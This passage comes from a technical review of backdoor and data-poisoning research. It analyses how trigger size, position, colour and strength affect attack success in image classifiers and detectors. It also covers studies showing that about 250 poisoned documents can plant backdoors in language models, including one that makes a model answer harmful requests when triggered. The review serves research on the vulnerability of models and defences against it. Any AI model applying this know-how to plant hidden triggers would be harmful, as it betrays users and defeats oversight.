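‖w‖ = m / ‖δ‖.

Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖², so learning the trigger adds a penalty of at least λm²/‖δ‖². Doubling the side length of a patch quadruples the number of changed pixels, which doubles ‖δ‖ and cuts this minimum penalty to a quarter. Doubling the change to each pixel reduces it by the same factor. A bigger or more visible trigger is therefore easier to learn, and the difference matters most when λ is large.

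The experiments in *Backdoor Learning Curves* are consistent with this. They include linear classifiers that separate two kinds of MNIST digits directly from the pixels, and poisoning gave such a classifier large weights in the corner where the trigger sat. The curves in the title come from training classifiers to minimise

L(clean examples) + β L(poisoned examples) + λΩ(w),

where L is the loss, Ω is the penalty on complex solutions, and β runs from 0 (ignore the poisoned examples) to 1 (count them in full). Each curve shows the loss on triggered test pictures as β increases. A classifier learns the trigger "fast" if this loss falls while β is still small, so speed here refers to how much weight the poisoned examples need and not to training time.

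The loss fell faster when the trigger grew from 3 by 3 pixels to 6 by 6 on MNIST, and from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the trigger covered the whole picture, and raising its maximum intensity from 10 to 75 also made the loss fall faster. With larger or more visible triggers, fewer settings produced classifiers that were accurate on clean pictures but failed to learn the backdoor.

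### The network matters as well

Most of these curves are for simple classifiers that separate two classes, but *Backdoor Learning Curves* also reports results for two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. These were trained on all ten classes of Imagenette, with triggers meant to make the network label each picture as the next class in the list. The table shows how often the triggers worked. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

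| Poison fraction (whole training set) | Epochs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

At the lower poison fraction, the choice of network changed the success rate by about 30 points, and longer training changed it by about 10. At the higher fraction, neither made much difference. The larger network was also slightly more accurate on clean pictures, so it may simply have had better features to start from.

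The slope at the start of the learning curve, which *Backdoor Learning Curves* proposes as a measure of vulnerability, barely distinguishes these networks. Its maximum is 1, and when estimated with the smallest step in β, it is above 0.995 in all eight cases, even though the success rates range from 42% to 95%.

Abad and colleagues also think that networks with more capacity learn triggers more readily, because VGG, the largest of their four, was usually the easiest to backdoor. Their AlexNet results don't fit this well, since AlexNet was the hardest to backdoor despite having around ten times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. When they froze it like the other networks, the ASR was nearly 0%. They then unfroze it one layer at a time, and the backdoor began to work once the whole classifier module (the last few layers) could change, but the ASR stayed low in most settings unless the square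 was large.

The final layers of AlexNet and VGG are very similar, and the large ones have 4,096 units each. The main difference is where the two networks apply dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Abad and colleagues suspect this difference explains AlexNet's resistance, but they aren't sure and did not test it by moving the dropout layers.

The TinyImageNet experiments required unfreezing still more of AlexNet, and its clean accuracy fell from about 46% to about 22%. Because the network gets most ordinary pictures wrong, it provides little evidence about which triggers are hard to learn.

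Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) report in *Mithridates* that training settings matter too. They measure a network's vulnerability by its resistance point, roughly the poison fraction at which the ASR is halfway between its values with no poisoning and with complete poisoning. The resistance point is lower for larger triggers and higher for fainter or more complex ones.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov estimated the least poisoned data a network could learn from by using a random pattern that covered 5% of each picture, about 51 pixels in CIFAR-10. The resistance point was 0.006% of the training set, or three pictures. They argue that any realistic trigger would need more, since an attacker who can cover that much of a picture at test time could fool an unpoisoned network with a specially designed patch and would not need a backdoor. The 0.006% figure is a plausible lower limit for ordinary dirty-label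 triggers, but it is empirical, and a trigger that suits a particular network unusually well might need less poisoned data.

They then searched for settings, such as the learning rate and regularisation strength, that kept the network accurate but made this pattern harder to learn. The best settings raised the resistance point three- to fivefold, with a small loss of accuracy. So the same trigger can need three pictures or perhaps a dozen, depending on how the network is trained.

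### Position

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found that square triggers worked about equally well in every corner, but worse in the middle unless they were large. On TinyImageNet, however, squares in the middle worked well and those in the corners mostly failed.

A digit usually fills the middle of an MNIST picture, so a square there covers or blends into the digit, while the corners are empty. Abad and colleagues suggest that TinyImageNet differs because its objects are less often centred. That could explain why the middle is no worse than the corners, but not obviously why triggers in the corners fail. The frozen networks may have features that respond weakly to small marks near the edge of a photograph. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

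Abad and colleagues take their results as a sign that convolutional networks sometimes use absolute position, even though position should in principle matter little to a network that applies the same filters everywhere. If so, a trigger that always appears in the same place should be easier to learn than one that moves around.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) directly test the effect of trigger position in object detectors, networks that find and label each object in a picture. One attack they examined, BadDet, alters only the training data and aims to make the detector label a traffic sign carrying the trigger as another class. They trained detectors with the trigger in either a fixed or a random position on the sign, and tested them in the same way.

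| Detector | Fixed position | Random position |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.25% | 84.90% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.74% | 93.96% |
| DINO | 94.05% | 83.39% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.57% | 93.25% |

Random placement lowered the attack success rate by 2 to 11 points. The network can still learn the trigger, but it has to recognise the same square against many different parts of a sign.

A network can also learn a trigger's size, so a mismatch in size at test time can lower the ASR, just as a weaker trigger can. Dunnett and colleagues also studied Align, an attack that aims to make objects disappear from the detector's output and uses triggers of one fixed size in training. When they scaled the trigger to fit each object at test time, the ASR on Faster R-CNN dropped from 61.81% to 38.23%. After training with triggers of random sizes, it was about 62% with both fixed-size and scaled triggers.

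### Colour

The clearest colour effect in Abad and colleagues' experiments was on MNIST, where white squares in the corners of the pictures worked as triggers but black ones gave a low ASR. The background is already black, so adding a black square changes almost nothing and gives the network nothing to learn.

On CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet learned small white squares much more readily than small black ones. In one comparison, the ASR was almost 90% for white and 10% for black. The squares had sides of 4%, and 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. They were in different corners, but white also did better when both were in the top right. In the middle of the picture, green worked at the smaller sizes, while black and white did so only on AlexNet. Green was also the most effective colour in the middle of TinyImageNet pictures. In the corners of those pictures, a large green square reached an ASR of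 up to 40%, while almost everything else failed.

Abad and colleagues conclude that no colour or position is best in all cases. Their data support this, although green triggers did well enough on photographs to suggest that the differences aren't random. Because they tested only one shade of green and no other hue, they can't show whether green is special or any strong colour would have done as well.

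Dunnett and colleagues put blue, green, red, yellow or multi-coloured squares at random positions on traffic signs, and trained two detectors either to misclassify the marked signs or to miss them. The table gives the ASR.

| Aim and detector | Blue | Green | Red | Yellow | Multi-coloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify, FCOS | 93.13% | 98.22% | 97.15% | 97.51% | 97.15% |
| Misclassify, DINO | 90.43% | 97.33% | 96.44% | 95.38% | 93.39% |
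| Miss, FCOS | 83.68% | 96.27% | 93.04% | 96.27% | 93.36% |
| Miss, DINO | 92.31% | 99.35% | 97.57% | 95.49% | 95.95% |

Dunnett and colleagues describe the effect of the trigger's appearance as minimal. All five colours clearly work, but blue is the worst in every row and green is the best or joint best. In the third row, the attack fails on 16% of signs with a blue square and on less than 4% with a green one. They chose red and yellow partly because these colours blend into many traffic signs, yet both did better than blue, which is the reverse of what a simple contrast effect would predict. (Blue is common on signs as well.)

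They point out one exception, which is accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the misclassification attack, DINO's mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, was 49.34 with the multi-coloured square and 53.46 with the blue one. They think the multi-coloured pattern loses too much detail when it is shrunk to fit a sign, so the detector can learn it reliably only with some loss of accuracy elsewhere. The other attack supports this explanation less, since a plain red square lowered the score just as much.

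These colour tests use Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, which poisons half of the training pictures and also changes the loss function to penalise the detector for recognising a marked sign correctly. An attack this strong will work with nearly any visible square. Colour could matter much more if the attack poisoned only a small share of the pictures and used an ordinary loss function.

### Do networks prefer one kind of cue?

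Researchers have studied more generally whether networks classify pictures mainly by texture, shape or colour. If they always relied mainly on the same feature, that might help predict which triggers are easy to learn.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always classified these pictures by shape. When a standard ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the texture almost four-fifths of the time. Training on pictures with scrambled textures shifted the network towards shape, so its preference for texture came at least partly from the training data.

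In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion. A forced choice between two cues shows which one a network favours, but not how much it depends on either. The researchers suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. Convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning small arrangements of edges rather than whole outlines. Medical models depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

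Neither experiment separates availability from predictivity, since a network may use texture only because texture predicts ImageNet labels well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They trained networks on data in which several cues, such as colour, shape and orientation, each predicted the label perfectly. When tested on pictures where the cues pointed to different labels, the networks relied much more on some cues than others, with colour ahead of shape and orientation. The researchers found that many more settings of a network's weights solve the task by colour than by shape or orientation. They attribute this to colour being simpler to describe, a form of simplicity bias.

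This is the closest of the three to a backdoor, although every picture contains every cue, as in Shah and colleagues' stacked images. A coloured square also has edges, a shape and a position, so a network that learns the square may not be using its colour.

In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use textured triggers but do not vary texture and colour separately, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of either. They study how a backdoor passes from one vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to another that learns from it. Their main trigger is a patch that always combines a background colour with a texture. The second is a faint random texture, with random colours, spread over the whole picture.

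Fu and colleagues vary only how strongly they blend this second trigger into the picture. When the second model never saw the trigger in training, its ASR rose from 27.37% at a 2% blend to 73.03% at 5% and 82.53% at 10%. Stronger blending increases the variation in colour and brightness together, so the result concerns the trigger's strength. Citing Geirhos and colleagues among others, Fu and colleagues suggest that natural textures in clean pictures partly activate the backdoor, but they say the mechanism is still unclear.

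### Why a preference for colour doesn't make one colour best

If networks learn colour cues more readily than shape cues, they can easily use a difference in colour between classes. How large that difference is for a particular trigger depends on the pictures around it, so a preference for colour doesn't by itself imply that red triggers are easier to learn than blue ones.

Contrast with the background explains part of this, as the black squares on MNIST show, but contrast in pixel values can't explain all of it. Abad and colleagues' green has RGB values of 102, 179 and 92. Against a mid-grey background (128 for all three), it changes a pixel by only about 30% as much as black or white does. Yet in the middle of CIFAR-10 pictures, it was the only colour that worked at small sizes on most of the networks. Photographs vary more in brightness than in hue, so a green square may stand out despite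 its low contrast in pixel values.

The colours in each class's clean pictures also matter. A trigger helps to predict the target class only to the extent that other classes lack it. Suppose 250 poisoned pictures have a green square in the middle, and 250 clean pictures from other classes have a similar green patch there. The network would be right only half the time if it relied on the green patch alone, so it would have to learn something more specific, such as the square's sharp edges. If the clean pictures with green patches belonged to the target class instead, they would strengthen the link between green patches and that class. The square might then be a positive trigger, with a raised ASR even before any poisoning.

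The best colour can therefore change with the dataset, the target class and the position of the square, even if the network's general biases stay the same. Abad and colleagues' networks also used frozen features from ImageNet, so a colour that these features detect easily might have no advantage in a network trained from scratch.

Abad and colleagues claim that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. They base this on AlexNet, which learned triggers better as they unfroze more of its layers. The claim is plausible, but their evidence is indirect because a pretrained network with some layers unfrozen still differs from one that starts with random weights.

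Abad and colleagues' results also can't be carried over to clean-label attacks, where the square would have to compete with the class features. Their budgets wouldn't carry over either. In a dataset with 200 classes of equal size, such as TinyImageNet, each class is 0.5% of the training set, so a clean-label attacker would have to mark every picture in the target class to match the smallest budget they tested.

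## How strong must a trigger be when few examples are poisoned?

An attacker who can poison only a few examples can compensate with a larger or more visible trigger. The experiments with coloured squares show this trade-off, but not how much stronger a trigger must become when the poison fraction falls by a factor of ten or a hundred. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the exact relationship for a very simple model.

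A budget curve gives the smallest trigger strength that reaches a chosen attack success rate at each poison fraction. If the poison fraction falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to reach the same rate in a model with fixed features, but only about three times as strong in a model that learns a feature for the trigger.

### Two clouds of points and one neuron

There are two classes of equal size. Each example is a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and each class follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution. One class is centred at μ and the other at −μ. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

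In this dirty-label attack, the attacker takes a fraction q of the examples in one class, shifts each of them by αv, and relabels them as the other class. The unit vector v is the direction of the trigger, and α is the trigger's strength. Because q is a share of one class, the poisoned share of the whole training set is q/2. Strength means the total length of the shift, not the largest change to any one pixel, so a faint pattern over many pixels can be as strong as a vivid one over a few.

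A single artificial neuron then gives each example a score,

f(x) = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c.

A negative score means the target class. The term w·x is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term measures how far x lies along a direction u, and b sets how much this feature counts. Training adjusts w, b and c to minimise the average squared difference between the score and the label, which is +1 or −1.

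The version with fixed features sets b to zero, leaving only the linear classifier. It represents lazy training, in which a network's internal features hardly change and only the weights that combine them adapt. Keeping the squared feature but pointing it in a random direction makes little difference, because in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the trigger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), so a random u would typically have about 1/55 of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger.

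In the version with a learned feature, Seddik and Seddik assume, without deriving it, that u has the greatest possible overlap with the trigger. To check this, they trained u along with the rest of the model, with 10% of the source class poisoned. The overlap reached 95% of the maximum for a moderately strong trigger and 64% for a very strong one, and the ASR stayed within 3 points of the best that any direction could give. They estimate that the learned feature matters more than the linear part even at much lower overlaps, as long as the overlap exceeds q^(1/4) of the maximum, which is about 32% at q = 0.01 and 10% at q = 0.0001.

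### Why a learned feature lowers the cost

With fixed features, the poisoned examples pull the weight in the trigger's direction towards the target class. The pull grows with the number of poisoned examples and the size of the shift, so the weight is roughly proportional to qα while the attack is weak. Adding the trigger to a test example moves it a distance α along that direction, so the score changes in proportion to qα². To keep that change constant as q falls, α has to grow in proportion to q^(−1/2).

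The squared feature responds to the trigger by about α² instead of α. Training makes b roughly proportional to qα², so a triggered test example changes the score in proportion to qα² × α² = qα⁴. As q shrinks, α therefore only has to grow in proportion to q^(−1/4). Squaring helps because it makes the trigger stand out more from natural variation. A shift ten times as large as the typical variation produces a response about 100 times as large as the typical response.

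Doubling the trigger's strength therefore makes up for poisoning only a quarter as many examples when the features are fixed, and only a sixteenth as many when the feature is learned. Abad and colleagues' finding that a patch's size matters more than the poison fraction is consistent with this. In both versions, the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to q², so it is tiny when q is small.

The exponent of −1/4 comes from the squaring. A feature that responded to the trigger differently would presumably give a different exponent, and Seddik and Seddik leave other kinds of neuron to future work. The claim that learned features make the curve flatter is more likely to hold in general than the exact exponent.

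### The strengths in numbers

To turn these proportions into strengths, we need to know how far apart the classes are. Let S be the distance from the centre of each cloud to the midpoint between them, in standard deviations. With S = 1.5, the best possible classifier is right 93.3% of the time. For small q, and a trigger direction that has nothing to do with the difference between the classes, the budget curves are

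fixed features: α = (1/T) × √(2k / ((1 − k)q))

learned feature: α = (1/T) × (4k / ((1 − k)q))^(1/4)

where k = S(S + z) / (1 + 2S²). The value of z depends on the ASR that the attacker wants and is 1.28 for an ASR of 90%. T is the whitened size of the trigger direction, meaning its size relative to how much the data naturally vary that way.

Seddik and Seddik don't work through this example, but putting S = 1.5 and T = 1 into their formulas gives k ≈ 0.759 and the following strengths for an ASR of 90%.

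| Poison fraction (share of the source class) | Fixed features | Learned feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 | 13.3 |

Because T is 1, these strengths are measured in standard deviations of natural variation. Even a shift of 251 standard deviations can be spread over many pixels. If all 3,072 numbers in an image varied independently and by the same amount, a strength of 251 would mean changing each by about 4.5 standard deviations, and a strength of 18.8 would mean changing each by about a third of one.

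The formulas are exact only in the limit of very small q. Seddik and Seddik also give an exact solution for any q, which can be used to check the strengths in the table. At q = 0.01, the approximation is excellent with fixed features, but with the learned feature a strength of 6.0 gives an ASR of only about 80%, and reaching 90% requires about 7.7. Squaring magnifies natural variation as well as the trigger, so an example one standard deviation below the mean has a response of 25 instead of 36. This variation matters less for stronger triggers, and at q = 0.0001 a strength of 18.8 gives about 89%.

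No trigger in this example can reach 100%, because its effect on the score levels off as its strength grows, and the examples deepest inside their own class are still classified correctly. The limit is about 98.5% for both versions. Learning a feature makes this limit easier to approach but doesn't raise it.

### Whitened size

The whitened size of the direction v is

T = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, divides by the variance in each direction. The whitened size of the whole trigger is αT. Since both budget curves contain the factor 1/T, doubling T halves the strength the attacker needs.

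Consider two pixels that vary independently and have nothing to do with the class. Suppose that one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other a standard deviation of 0.5, so that

Σ = [ 4 0 ; 0 0.25 ] and Σ⁻¹ = [ 0.25 0 ; 0 4 ].

A trigger that changes only the more variable pixel has v = (1, 0) and T = √0.25 = 0.5. One that changes only the steadier pixel has v = (0, 1) and T = √4 = 2. The small-q formulas give the strengths below, again for q = 0.01, S = 1.5 and an ASR of 90%.

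| Pixel that the trigger changes | T | Strength, fixed features | Strength, learned feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies a lot (standard deviation 2) | 0.5 | 50.1 | 11.9 |
| Varies little (standard deviation 0.5) | 2 | 12.5 | 3.0 |

The trigger on the steadier pixel needs only a quarter of the strength. This makes sense because a change of 3 units is ordinary in a pixel that often varies by 2 or more, but very unusual in one that rarely varies by more than 1.

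By Seddik and Seddik's formula, T is small when the trigger points along directions in which the data already vary, and such triggers must be stronger. Their written description of T mistakenly says the reverse. Their proofs and numerical results depend on the formula, not the description, but the mistake may have affected their choice of experiment. For the image datasets, they pointed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance to imitate a stealthy attacker, and by their formula that direction requires the strongest trigger.

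Other work supports the formula. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied linear classifiers where the number of dimensions is within a constant factor of the number of examples. For the squared loss, they proved that the most effective trigger points in the direction in which the data vary least. They also trained ResNet-18 to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned, and triggers along low-variance directions again worked best.

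Wang, Kundu and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023). In their analysis, the best trigger moves examples in the direction where clean data become rare fastest. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed.

The black corners of MNIST pictures come close to this extreme, which may be why white squares worked so well there. Photographs also have low-variance directions. Their neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so even a faint checkerboard is large after whitening.

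In practice there is a limit to how much low variance can help. In Flynn and colleagues' analysis, the trigger's influence depends on its direction through the quantity

1 / (λ + τs²),

where s² is the variance in that direction, λ is the penalty on large weights, and τ is a positive number that depends on the data and the loss. Once τs² is much smaller than λ, reducing the variance further gains almost nothing, because the penalty applies even where the clean data don't vary.

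### A trigger can be too strong in training

The budget curve applies when the trigger has the same strength in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues considered an attacker whose test-time trigger has a fixed strength, perhaps because it has to fit on a sticker, but who can choose any strength for the training examples. As the training strength increases, the ASR rises to a peak and then falls.

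A very strong trigger is easy to detect, so the classifier can fit the poisoned examples with only a small weight in the trigger's direction. This small weight is then not enough for the weaker trigger at test time. For the squared loss, the average weight in the trigger's direction has the form

Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C do not depend on the training strength α. It grows with α at first and later shrinks. The peak is at α = √(B/C), and for small poison fractions this is proportional to (poison fraction)^(−1/2), the same exponent that Seddik and Seddik found for fixed features.

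If the test-time trigger is as strong as the training trigger, its effect on the score is the weight times α, which gives Aα² / (B + Cα²). This effect levels off as α grows instead of falling, so the curve also has the same shape as in Seddik and Seddik's model.

The peak also appeared in ResNet-18 with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger in the corner of the image. A low ASR can therefore result from training on a trigger that was too easy to detect, if the trigger used at test time was weaker. Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, because poisoned examples with a strong trigger interfere less with the ordinary task.

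### How far the experiments support the budget curve

Seddik and Seddik tested their neuron on artificial data and on three pairs of image classes: 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They replaced the images with 10,000 random points drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same mean and covariance, then poisoned some of the points. With poison fractions from 0.01 to 0.36 of the source class, the fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4.

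This confirms that the calculations hold for finite samples, but the test data were Gaussian by construction, so it doesn't show that real pictures behave like Gaussian data.

Some of the reported results are also hard to reconcile with the theory, under which the versions with and without the learned feature should be about equally accurate on clean data. A linear classifier is already the best possible for two Gaussian clouds of equal size and the same shape, so the squared feature should not improve clean accuracy. But on MNIST, with q = 0.01 and a strength of 1, clean accuracy was 97% with the learned feature and 85% without it. Something else must have differed between the two versions, and it may have contributed to the gap in ASR, which was 97% with the feature and 15% without it. On the artificial data, both versions had a clean accuracy of 93%, and at q = 0.01 and a strength of 5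 the ASR was 70% with the learned feature and 33% without it.

A separate experiment compared training a neural network with fixed features (lazy training) and with learned features (rich training) on the same four datasets. The network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction, whether the target ASR was 60% or 90%. Seddik and Seddik don't describe the network's architecture or give fitted exponents for it, so the result supports the ordering but not the exponent of −1/4.

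The ordering also fits Abad and colleagues' results for frozen and unfrozen versions of AlexNet, although their frozen features were pretrained, not random.

All of these experiments used dirty-label attacks. In the theory, the pull towards the target class comes from examples whose content contradicts their label, so the budget curve doesn't apply to attacks that leave the labels correct.

### A near-constant number of documents

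In language models, the fraction of poisoned data sometimes seems to matter little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier experiments had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for the largest models.

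Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training data per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

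The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable each token is) by more than 50.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, and the increase was over 200 by the end of training. It didn't work with 100 documents. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, particularly with 500 documents.

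In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and added examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Although the share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

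How the poisoned examples were grouped had some effect. Training updates the model after each batch of examples, and the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that crowding the examples into fewer batches therefore wastes some.

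The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar.

The share of poisoned data matters for some kinds of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that damage to a model's ability to predict clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share, but they did not test backdoors.

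### Why the theory explains only part of this

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of Souly and colleagues' finding. The result partly supports this comparison, since diluting the poisoned examples with clean data raises the required trigger strength less when a model learns features than when its features are fixed. But the required strength still rises. If the number of poisoned examples stays the same and the corpus becomes 16 times larger, the poison fraction falls to a sixteenth, and the trigger must be 16^(1/4) = 2 times as strong, or four times as strong with fixed features.

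When each model was trained on the usual amount of data for its size, the largest model's corpus was about 22 times the size of the smallest's. By the same formula, the trigger should have had to be about 2.2 times as strong for the largest model, but the same phrase still worked.

The trigger phrase may have been stronger than necessary, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and, in the theory, only the ratio of poisoned to clean data matters. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following shares of poisoned data for a model with 600 million parameters.

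| Poisoned documents | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Did the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 billion (half the usual amount) | 0.0028% | No |
| 250 | 24 billion (double the usual amount) | 0.0018% | Yes |

In models of the same size, the backdoor failed at the larger poison fraction but worked at the smaller one, so a budget curve that depends only on poison fraction can't explain the result.

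One difficulty is that Seddik and Seddik's model assumes unlimited training data. It includes the fraction of examples that are poisoned but not their number, so it can't represent a network that needs a minimum number of poisoned examples to learn a trigger. At a poison fraction of 0.0001, for example, the model treats one poisoned example in a source class of 10,000 the same as 100 in a source class of a million.

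The theory also assumes that clean data vary in the trigger's direction. Any reliance on the trigger then makes predictions on clean examples slightly noisier, and the total added error grows with the amount of clean data. Ordinary documents presumably almost never contain the trigger phrase, so learning to respond to it adds almost no error on them, however many there are. In the theory's terms, such a trigger has a nearly infinite whitened size, and Wang and colleagues found that an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed in that case. The limit might then be the number of updates the model needs to learn the link. This would explain the near-constant count and fit Marty and colleagues' compression account, but it was not tested in any of these experiments.

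Souly and colleagues offer another possible reason. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution when the model and its corpus grow together. This effect can't explain the results for models of the same size, although those results cover only a fourfold range of clean data in pretraining.

### Does the constant count hold for other backdoors?

No independent group seems to have repeated the main pretraining experiment yet. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of behaviours, and they note that more complex ones might need more data. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that makes a model safe and helpful. In the Pythia experiments, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, even among backdoors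 that started with an almost perfect ASR.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence on more complex behaviour. It studies backdoors in models that carry out tasks as agents. The poisoned share of the pretraining data was 0.1%, roughly 30 to 600 times the shares at which 250 documents had worked. Even so, the ASR was low after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning applied after pretraining. When the poisoned documents described the unwanted behaviour, 10% to 13% of requests set off the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts in the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with only 1% to 2% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. When the documents demonstrated the behaviour instead, the figure was at most 1% for every model size on one set of test requests.

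These results suggest that Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents may not apply to complex backdoors that also have to survive later training. They don't contradict the figure, which came from simpler behaviours measured immediately after the poisoned training.

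## Why is a trigger harder to learn when the labels are correct?

A trigger that works well in a dirty-label attack often fails when the same number of poisoned pictures are correctly labelled. The usual explanation is that the trigger competes with the class features. A network that recognises birds will label a poisoned bird correctly anyway, so learning the trigger barely reduces the loss. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) points out that a poisoned truck relabelled "bird" looks almost the same as the clean trucks in the training set, so the network has to rely heavily on the trigger to tell them apart.

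In text classification, as in image classification, researchers generally believe that clean-label attacks are harder because the text already fits its label, as Kirci and Gursoy (2025) note in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*.

### How strongly each picture pulls on the trigger

We can calculate the size of this effect for a classifier with two classes and the logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss that most image classifiers use. Let m be a picture's margin, meaning the score for its given label minus the score for the other label. The model gives the label a probability of

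p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

and the loss is −log p. Suppose that the trigger adds wτ to the margin, where τ is the trigger's size and w is the weight that training has given it so far. The loss then changes with w at the rate

d(−log p)/dw = −(1 − p)τ.

Each training step therefore increases w by an amount proportional to (1 − p)τ. The trigger has the same size in every poisoned picture, so the pictures differ in how much they increase w only because of 1 − p, the probability the model still assigns to the other label.

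| Poisoned picture | Margin | p | Pull on the trigger's weight (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily recognised bird, correct label | +4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Ambiguous bird, correct label | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truck relabelled "bird" | −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

In a single step, the relabelled truck moves the weight about 55 times as far as the easy bird does, and the ambiguous bird moves it about 28 times as far.

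The gap widens as the network learns the trigger. The trigger has to add 4 to the score for "bird" to make the model undecided about a new truck with a margin of −4. At that point, the relabelled truck in the training set has a margin of 0 and still pulls with a strength of 0.5, while the easy bird's margin has risen to +8 and its pull has fallen to 0.0003. Easy birds therefore almost stop contributing before the trigger is strong enough to change the model's prediction for a new truck like this.

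The exact numbers depend on the loss function. The hinge loss is zero for any example whose margin is above 1, so with that loss the easy bird would contribute nothing to the gradient.

### What a single step leaves out

An untrained network can't yet distinguish birds from trucks, so every margin starts near 0 and every poisoned picture contributes about equally to learning the trigger, whether or not its label is correct. Correctly labeled pictures contribute less only as the network learns the class features. A trigger that the network learns before then could succeed even on easy pictures, so the total contribution over training matters more than the contribution at any one step.

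The example also gives the trigger its own weight, whereas a real network detects it with filters that also respond to natural patterns. Clean pictures from other classes may contain similar edges or colours, and training on them lowers the weight again.

Poisoned pictures also share class features with clean ones. The network learns about wings from thousands of clean bird pictures, which raises the margin of a poisoned bird picture even if the network has learned nothing from that picture. A poisoned picture is therefore easier to classify when it closely resembles the clean pictures in its class.

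Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) analysed a similar competition over the whole of training in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. One feature appears in every example of a class, and a second appears in only a fraction λ of them. Neither appears in the other class, so both are perfect evidence for the label. A network with one hidden layer trains until it gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, its confidence in an example that contains only the second feature is then at most

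1 / (1 + e^(−λ log((1 − δ)/δ))).

If λ is 0.1 and the network's confidence on its training examples is 99.99%, the limit is 72%. If λ is 0.01, the limit is 52%, barely better than a guess. Tachet des Combes and colleagues called this gradient starvation, because the common feature shrinks the gradient the network needs to learn the rare one.

They didn't discuss backdoors, but a clean-label attack has the same structure, with class features in every picture of the target class and the trigger in only a few. The comparison is inexact because their proof assumes that the two features are equally large and that the common one is identical in every example.

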